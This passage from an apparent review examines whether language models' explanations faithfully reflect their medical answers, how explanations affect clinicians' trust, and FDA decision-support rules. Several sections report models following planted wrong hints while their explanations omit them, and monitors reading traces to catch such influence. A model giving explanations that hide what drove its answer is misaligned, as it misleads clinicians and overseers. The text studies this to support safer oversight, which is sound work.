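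The researchers also edited the questions, for example by changing "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 73% of cases, the new chain of thought did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form.

The 73% figure is less worrying than it seems, because two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them. A model could reasonably have kept its answer, perhaps ignoring a detail that made no difference to that answer. The edits to the reasoning are better evidence, but the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have solved it again without relying on the edited reasoning.

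Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning does not necessarily misdescribe what did drive the answer, and it may still help a reader check the answer. Most of the models were also small or old. The researchers included the three closed models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, only in tests that compared answers, because they had not stored the edited reasoning for those models.

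Exam questions may also understate how much the reasoning can matter. A model may not need intermediate steps to recall that acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness, but it is more likely to need them to combine three relatives' ages with a guideline. Barez and colleagues suggest that this may make chains of thought more faithful on harder tasks.

### Moving the answer and planting a hint

A tester can add an influence, instead of removing something the model cites, and see whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues tried this in two ways.

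In one test, each prompt contained three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a new question with a different correct option. A model that chose B and defended it on medical grounds would have given an unfaithful explanation, but ChatGPT-5 and Claude each chose B for only 2 of the 100 questions, and Gemini for 1. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but the position had little influence on the models' choices. Older models did worse on a similar test, in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues.

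Gemini, however, answered 80% of questions correctly when the right option was B, as in the examples, and 97% when it was not. This would fit a tendency to avoid B, which Gemini also did not mention in its explanations. Afolabi and colleagues concluded that position had minimal influence.

Their other method was much blunter. They added a line to the question saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

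| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the option in the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The study's best evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from the questions with a wrong hint. With the hint, ChatGPT-5 gave a different answer to 72 of the 100 questions, and its explanations never acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, which would have warned a reader, but it followed the hint just as often when it acknowledged it as when it didn't.

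The researchers used software to search for phrases such as "according to the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements. Models also learn to follow instructions, and few medical records contain a line stating the correct answer. But a record may well contain another doctor's conclusion, and a model could follow it in the same way.

The result is another reason to doubt VariantBench's measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can include the relevant number even if the model followed a hint.

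### What newer reasoning models disclose

Many recent models produce a long reasoning trace before they write the response the user sees. The hint might have appeared in the traces from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini, but Afolabi and colleagues could examine only the short explanations in the responses.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two kinds of text. They tested GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and two open models whose full traces they could read: gpt-oss-120b and R1-14B, a small model based on DeepSeek R1. To each of 8,627 medical questions, they added either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked what the models disclosed.

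| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response mentioned the invented evidence | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response mentioned the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4 followed invented evidence far less often than the open models did, but it still followed the bare assertion about half the time and seldom mentioned it. The open models' reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, so the traces contained much of what the responses left out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital using one of these models usually cannot check the full trace for such omissions.

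An assertion raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, and by 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. This makes the copied line in the 58-year-old's record worrying, because "no genetics referral needed" looks like a doctor's judgement.

A response that does not mention the misleading sentence should give a clinician little reassurance. Among such responses, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 61% of the time when the sentence was a bare assertion and 2% of the time when it was invented evidence. The clinician would not know which kind of misleading text was in the record, if any.

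Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers influenced by something outside the clinical evidence. They set it to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of clean cases. When it read gpt-oss-120b's trace, it caught 46% of these answers, or 78% if its prompt described typical warning signs. When it read responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model. The 78% is probably optimistic because they took the warning signs from the same data, but even without those signs, gpt-oss-120b's trace was clearly more useful than its response.

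Hint tests also have limits. If a model rarely mentions a hint that changes its answer, its explanations are incomplete. But a model that always mentions the hint could still leave out another influence that nobody tested, and an explanation that omits the hint may still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found some evidence that R1-14B's written reasoning influenced its answers even when it didn't mention the added sentence that had prompted it. They took 40 traces that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence, cut each one at various points, and attached the first part to the original question, without the added sentence. R1-14B then completed the reasoning and answered. About a third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the added sentence had been the invented evidence, compared with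 about 70% when it had been the bare assertion. The test used one small model and a selected set of traces, so larger models may behave differently.

### How convincing the answers were

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay readers to rate the same models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. The scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

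| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay readers: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay readers: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

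The physicians found clear differences between the three models in accuracy and completeness but almost none in logic, so a logical answer can still be less accurate than another. Lay readers trusted all three models about equally. Their trust in individual ChatGPT-5 answers correlated with the physicians' ratings for logic (0.50) but had almost no correlation with the ratings for accuracy (0.03). For Gemini, trust correlated with both accuracy (0.47) and logic (0.45).

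With so few questions and raters, these correlations are rough. The ratings also measure quality and plausibility, not faithfulness, because the physicians saw only the finished text. They could not have known whether a hidden hint, or anything else the text left out, had produced the answer.

### Reasoning errors in real oncology notes

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, looked for errors visible in GPT-4's written responses. They developed a classification of errors from 600 responses to the notes of 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about 24 men with prostate cancer at the Mayo Clinic. They removed each doctor's assessment and plan from the notes and had GPT-4 extract facts, analyse them or recommend care, reasoning step by step.

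The classification has three levels. The broadest separates problems such as misunderstanding the question from faulty reasoning. The next describes how the reasoning went wrong, for example through a missing step or a false association between two facts. The most specific uses names from research on human thinking, such as confirmation bias (favouring facts that fit an early impression) and anchoring bias (giving too much weight to an initial finding). "Stark omission" covers reasoning that leaves out something important. These names describe patterns in GPT-4's text, and GPT-4 may not have made the mistakes for the same reasons as people.

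Reviewers found some kind of error in 23.1% of the prostate cancer responses and a reasoning error in 19.7%. The abstract gives 23% for reasoning errors, apparently by mistake. Confirmation bias was the most common problem when GPT-4 extracted or analysed facts, and anchoring bias was the most common when it recommended care. Errors were more frequent in advanced disease, where treatment decisions tend to be harder.

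Reviewers also compared 487 treatment recommendations with the 2024 NCCN guidelines and scored each from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal). Recommendations with reasoning errors scored much lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omissions were most strongly linked to the lowest scores. Misunderstandings of the question or the note were rare and did little harm.

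This association does not show that the faulty reasoning caused the bad advice. Difficult cases could cause both, and a reviewer who dislikes a recommendation may look harder for a flaw in the reasoning above it. The study also did not test whether the reasoning was faithful. If GPT-4 wrote that a scan showed no spread when the scan did show spread, the false statement might have produced the recommendation or merely accompanied it. Either way, a clinician who notices the error has good reason to distrust the recommendation.

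Automatic graders were much less reliable than the reviewers. Kenaston and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the breast and pancreatic cancer responses by checking for each type of error in turn. Claude's classification matched the reviewers' for 53 of the 120 responses with errors (44%), and the other two models' matched for 34 and 35. In some of the mismatches, the grader had detected the error but put it in the wrong category. The graders also flagged errors in 6% to 9% of the 483 sound responses.

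A hospital could use such a grader to pick out responses for closer review, but should not assume that the rest are sound. Both GPT-4 and the graders are now old, so the error rates do not apply to current models. Oncologists also did not answer the same questions, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 made more mistakes than a doctor would.

### When step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking a model to show its reasoning can also make its answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on 87 tasks. The tasks used real clinical text in nine languages and included extracting information and assigning diagnosis codes.

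Telling models to reason step by step lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models (86%). Scores fell only a little for the stronger models (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o) and more for weaker ones. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

The loss was greatest when the reasoning was long. Question difficulty alone probably does not explain this. Although long reasoning often goes with hard questions, Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on the same questions. The loss was smaller when the reasoning kept to medical concepts in the note. Wrong answers tended to follow reasoning with more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations.

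One possible explanation is that many of these tasks only require finding a fact. A model that writes a paragraph about a platelet count in the note has more chances to make a mistake than one that just copies the number. Step-by-step reasoning may help more with a task such as RareDAI's choice between a panel and an exome, where the model has to weigh several considerations.

The results are from 2025, and some newer models reason before answering even when the user doesn't ask them to. A clinic should therefore measure accuracy with and without visible reasoning on its own records. It might accept a loss of 1 or 2 points of accuracy if the reasoning reveals enough errors that the answer alone would hide.

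### What readers can still catch

A model's explanation gives a clinician specific statements to check, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *When AI joins the table*, a study of tumour board decisions for soft tissue sarcoma, two experts found that a model had named a chromosome translocation instead of the *MDM2* amplification in the patient's record. Another output recommended radiotherapy on the assumption that the patient had already had surgery. Buhr and colleagues report that members of the Mainz tumour board caught similar mistakes.

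A written explanation can also reveal that a model applied the wrong criterion. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* reports 52 reasoning defects in model responses about 100 invented patients with kidney disease. Errors about drugs, such as an invented allergic cross-reaction, accounted for 33 of them. In the other 19, the model used stricter safety limits than the study did, which may have been reasonable caution. Without the explanation, a doctor might see that the model had advised against a drug but not know that it did so because of an allergy risk that does not exist.

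Like RareDAI's checklist, an explanation can also show that evidence is missing. An oncologist who reads "no relative with ovarian cancer recorded" can ask the 58-year-old about her aunt.

However, readers do not always agree on what is wrong with an answer. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts read GPT-5's treatment recommendations for 60 real cases and marked any that contained invented information. They flagged 24 cases, but no two experts flagged the same one. Either the expert who flagged a case was usually wrong, or the other three missed something. A second reader may therefore help, but agreement between readers does not guarantee that an answer is sound.

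### What each kind of trace can show

Readers are least likely to notice facts that an explanation leaves out, and models often give no warning that anything is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When researchers cut the information from a complete history to 20% of it, the share of cases in which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Several of the authors work for a company, Atman Labs, and the paper concerns chatbots that assess patients without a clinician, but a model that reads an incomplete referral letter could be just as confident.

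Somebody has to read the record without relying on the explanation to find facts that the explanation omitted. A tester can check for an unstated influence by changing the suspected cause and running the model again, several times with each version because answers vary. For the 58-year-old, the tester would delete the copied line about genetics and change nothing else. To learn how often the system is wrong, a clinic has to score it on cases with known answers, including patients it did not flag.

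| Kind of trace | What a clinician can verify | What it cannot show | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought written before the answer | Whether the stated facts are in the record and each step follows | Facts it never mentions; a hint or shortcut that steered it; how often similar reasoning leads to a wrong answer | Read the full record independently; remove the suspected hint or change a stated fact and rerun; score answers on cases with known answers |
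| Rationale written after the answer | Whether the reasons are true and would justify the answer | Evidence against the answer; what produced the answer; whether a wrong answer would get an equally good defence | Search for contrary evidence; change a stated reason and request a fresh answer; test whether reviewers can tell rationales for right answers from those for wrong ones |
| Cited passages | Whether the source exists, says what the system reports and concerns the right patient or variant | A contradictory passage elsewhere; whether the model used the citation; how often the search misses an important document | Search the whole record or literature; remove the passage and rerun; count missed passages in records that experts have read in full |
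| Rule applied | Whether the rule matches the current guideline and the patient's facts meet its conditions | A fact that nobody entered; whether software ran the rule or a model only named it; how often the inputs are wrong | Compare the inputs with the full record; inspect the software's log and move an input across the threshold; audit patients whom the rule selected and patients it did not |

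## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Clinicians can object to a model's advice if its explanation invents an allergy or gets the patient's age wrong, but a busy clinician may not notice the mistake. Researchers have tested whether doctors catch errors by giving them right and wrong advice and comparing their decisions. Advice from a language model usually raises doctors' average accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning may raise it further. But doctors still accept much of the wrong advice, sometimes because an explanation or citation makes it look well supported.

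### Radiologists with and without an explanation

The largest experiment on the format of explanations is reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

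The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The rest saw output from GPT-4, including its mistakes. Of these, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a differential diagnosis (five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification), and 23 saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no model (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
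|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first item, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. For the differential, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on the list.

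Only the radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought clearly did better than those working without a model. They scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a differential diagnosis. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis followed a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as those who saw the reasoning, which supports this view. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others.

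Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when GPT-4 gave a chain of thought as when it gave a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference. Radiologists also accepted its correct answers slightly more often with the chain of thought. The chain of thought seems to have made the advice better and more persuasive without making wrong advice easier to reject.

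Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group were also about as likely to follow a correct GPT-4 diagnosis when its explanation was incorrect (94%) as when it was correct (91%).

The researchers tried to separate the effect of format from the quality of the answers by adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the chain-of-thought group still performed best. But the chain of thought had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all three formats. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a differential, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without a model. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so they are weak evidence of how radiologists handle wrong advice.

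The figures for wrong advice are also rough, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases across formats. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake without GPT-4 still counts as having followed it.

### How an average gain can hide harm

If a model is usually right, a large benefit in those cases can outweigh serious harm in the few where it is wrong. For a model with error rate *e*,

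change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain when the model is right − *e* × loss when it is wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients, and clinicians' accuracy rises by 10 percentage points when it is right and falls by 40 points when it is wrong. Overall, their accuracy rises by 5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). If a clinic then uses the model for patients with sparse records, and it is wrong for 30% of them, accuracy falls by 5 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40), even though the clinicians are no more likely to accept wrong advice than before.

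Harm can also look negligible when researchers report it as a share of all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an image model, not a language model. Pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 readings, so this happened in about one in ten of the readings where the model was wrong.

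In routine care, the harm can be closer in size to the benefit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. The system made actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's first draft was gone from the final version, but counting only improved notes would have missed the 67 harmful recommendations.

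Better clinical decisions may not improve patients' health in the short term. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a model's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in Pakistan, publishing the plan in *Trust or Verify* and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult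 GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

Physicians given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the original advice also chose the right leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

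The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even greater. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

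Explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

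Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms read correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

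We found no trial that gave genetic counsellors, laboratory geneticists or oncologists language model outputs with planted errors, although one may exist. Yu (2025) comes fairly close with a study of rare blood diseases, and warns that biased model outputs may mislead clinicians.

Another close comparison, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), involves tumour testing but not language models. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, which helps a laboratory judge whether it contains enough cancer for DNA testing. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with AI advice, the advice led them to move their estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. A wrong estimate at this step could lead a laboratory to sequence a sample with too little tumour and miss a treatable variant.

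### Fewer mistakes, but more confident ones

RaDaR (Rare Disease navigatoR) is an open language model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes. It has 32 billion parameters, small enough for some hospitals to run themselves. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether RaDaR helped physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics. Of the 84 physicians who enrolled, 76 finished.

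Each physician diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but not use language models, while the other group had the internet and RaDaR. Unaided accuracy was similar, at 11.5% and 13.3%. With help, it rose to 28.0% in the control group and 49.4% in the RaDaR group, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7). Both groups spent just under four minutes per case.

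That is a large gain on very hard cases, even considering that the graders accepted closely related diagnoses as correct. But the physicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the RaDaR group, 65.9% of wrong diagnoses had a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the control group.

Because the RaDaR group made fewer mistakes, those percentages have different totals. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

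| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 200 | 180 |
| Wrong | 144 (72%) | 91 (51%) |
| Wrong with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
| Wrong with lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |

RaDaR reduced the share of diagnoses that were wrong but increased the share that were both wrong and confident. A confident physician is less likely to order another test or refer the patient to a geneticist, so the remaining mistakes could take longer to discover. However, this was an exploratory analysis of test cases, and the study did not examine what physicians would have done next.

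Chen and colleagues did not report results separately for cases RaDaR got right and cases it got wrong. They also had no group that saw RaDaR's list without its reasoning, so the trial cannot show whether the explanations improved accuracy, inflated confidence or did both.

### Changing how clinicians review advice

A common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%. Physicians' answers without the model averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered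 first.

The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects against bad advice. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Transcripts suggested that its analysis still favoured their answers. A second opinion is less useful if the model has already seen the clinician's answer, so the software should withhold that answer until the model has finished its own analysis.

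A study of cited passages shows that having physicians answer before they see a model's answer is not enough to prevent false reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a retrieval system they built for dermatology, with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own.

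Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which CORA's advice could have changed the outcome.

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
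| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians usually gave up their own correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. A paper on a neighbouring *BRCA2* variant could mislead a scientist in the same way.

The figures are based on only 48 decisions with wrong advice, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The study also had no group without citations, so part of the overall gain may have come from thinking again.

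Citations alone should not be treated as a safeguard. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* describes a study in which physicians trusted UroBot, a retrieval system for urological cancers, more than ordinary ChatGPT. UroBot was also more often correct, so some of that trust was deserved, but it is not evidence that physicians would catch UroBot's errors. A better prompt for the reviewer might be "Which sentence proves this?", with the option to answer "none".

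Recording the first answer is still worthwhile because it shows when an answer later changes. Chanda and colleagues needed those first answers to count the 23 that went from right to wrong.

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a study of warnings about uncertainty, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 72 trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

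This warning does not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning, which is an advantage if that account is incomplete. But the published summary combines results from sound and flawed cases, so the physicians may have rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both. It is also unclear whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped.

The benefit may be smaller in practice because half of the trial's cases were flawed. If only 5% of recommendations are wrong, and a light turns red for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, about 70% of red lights will be false alarms, and clinicians may learn to ignore them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a warning system in Kenya, found that the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved had slipped back by the end of the period, which the researchers took as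 a sign of disengagement. Other clinicians triggered fewer warnings over time, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes.

There is less evidence on reviewers' workload. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of estimates, with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. This suggests that a clinic should make each check easier as well as reduce the number of checks. None of these trials varied how many outputs one person had to review, so there is no tested limit for a clinic to adopt.

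### Useful explanations that may be unfaithful

An explanation can improve decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues measured what radiologists decided, not whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful, and they acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful. The average improvement they found is therefore compatible with the evidence that models' explanations leave out factors that influenced their answers.

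If GPT-4 explains its answer by saying that a scan shows a widened pancreatic duct, the radiologist can check the scan for it, whether or not that finding influenced the answer.

An explanation helps a clinician catch an error only if the clinician can check the claim and knows what to look for. The radiologists had the images in front of them, but an oncologist checking a family history has to search the record or ask the patient.

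Clinicians may also rely on a model most when they are least able to judge its advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% after reviewing AI recommendations, with very few harmful changes. One physician rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. But the physicians relied on the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their own field.

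RaDaR's training raises the same doubt about its reasoning as RareDAI's training does. When the model that generated RaDaR's training examples got a diagnosis wrong, the researchers gave it the correct one and had it write a new chain of thought. Some of the examples therefore justified an answer the model had already been given.

A clinic could test whether explanations help clinicians check advice or merely persuade them by randomly showing or hiding the explanations on cases that include planted errors. If explanations help with checking, showing them should widen the gap between how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the radiology experiment, that gap was about 60 percentage points with a single diagnosis and only slightly larger with a chain of thought.

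## What the law and professional bodies require

US regulation of decision support also depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which puts it under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support, partly on the theory that professionals will use their own judgement if they can review the reasons for a recommendation.

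### The four conditions for exemption

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about the patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines and published studies.
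- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Exempt software does not go through FDA review, so exemption is no evidence that a product works.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The agency published it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance is not binding, but it describes for developers where the agency plans to enforce the law. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that it added conditions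 with no clear basis in the statute.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA expected such software to offer several options. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides, explain that software with one recommendation still fails the condition on recommendations, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA could reverse that policy without asking Congress. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, slightly overstates the change when it concludes that such software can now count as exempt.

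### Applying the conditions to four tools

The FDA (2026) gives dozens of examples, and several resemble tools for genetic testing and cancer care. They suggest the following classification.

| Tool | What it reads | What it gives the professional | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility flag | Age, diagnoses and family history | A suggestion to consider a germline test | Exempt if the professional can review the basis |
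| Work-up list | Clinic notes and written reports | A list of missing tests | Exempt on the same terms, but a device if it analyses the scans themselves |
| Variant classifier | Sequence data | A class for each variant | Device |
| Treatment suggestion | Diagnosis, pathology results and treatment history | A list of options or a single plan | A list can be exempt; a single plan is a device function, which the FDA may choose not to regulate |

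The closest example to an eligibility flag is software that reads a patient's family history, mammogram results and *BRCA1* status, then suggests that a professional consider more frequent mammograms. A flag for Ruth would instead suggest a genetic test. To meet the review condition, the flag should show the NCCN criterion and its version, the facts that matched it and any expected information that was missing.

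The review condition does little to help with missed cases, because the software has made no recommendation to review. The FDA counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias, but its advice on what to display mostly concerns recommendations the software has made.

Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device function under the guidance, so a clinic that adds a patient chatbot to an exempt flagging tool may bring part of the system under FDA oversight. An agent that files insurance requests probably falls outside device law, because Congress separately exempted software for a health facility's administrative support. A clinic therefore cannot assume that the FDA has checked whether such an agent stops when it should.

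The FDA's examples suggest that a work-up list like the Cancer Copilot's could be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA exempts software that matches a patient's record to guidelines or lists next steps, and one of its examples is software that recommends companion diagnostic tests, which show whether a particular drug suits a patient. The software can use a radiologist's written findings, but it becomes a device if it measures the tumour from the scan.

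A variant classifier that works on sequence data does not qualify for the exemption from FDA device regulation, however well it explains its results, because the exemption excludes software that analyses patterns. The FDA counts as patterns both DNA sequences and variant call format files, which list the places where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. It counts judging a pattern's clinical relevance as analysis. A commercial version of the Boston system for unsolved cases would probably be a device because the system read a table of each child's variants.

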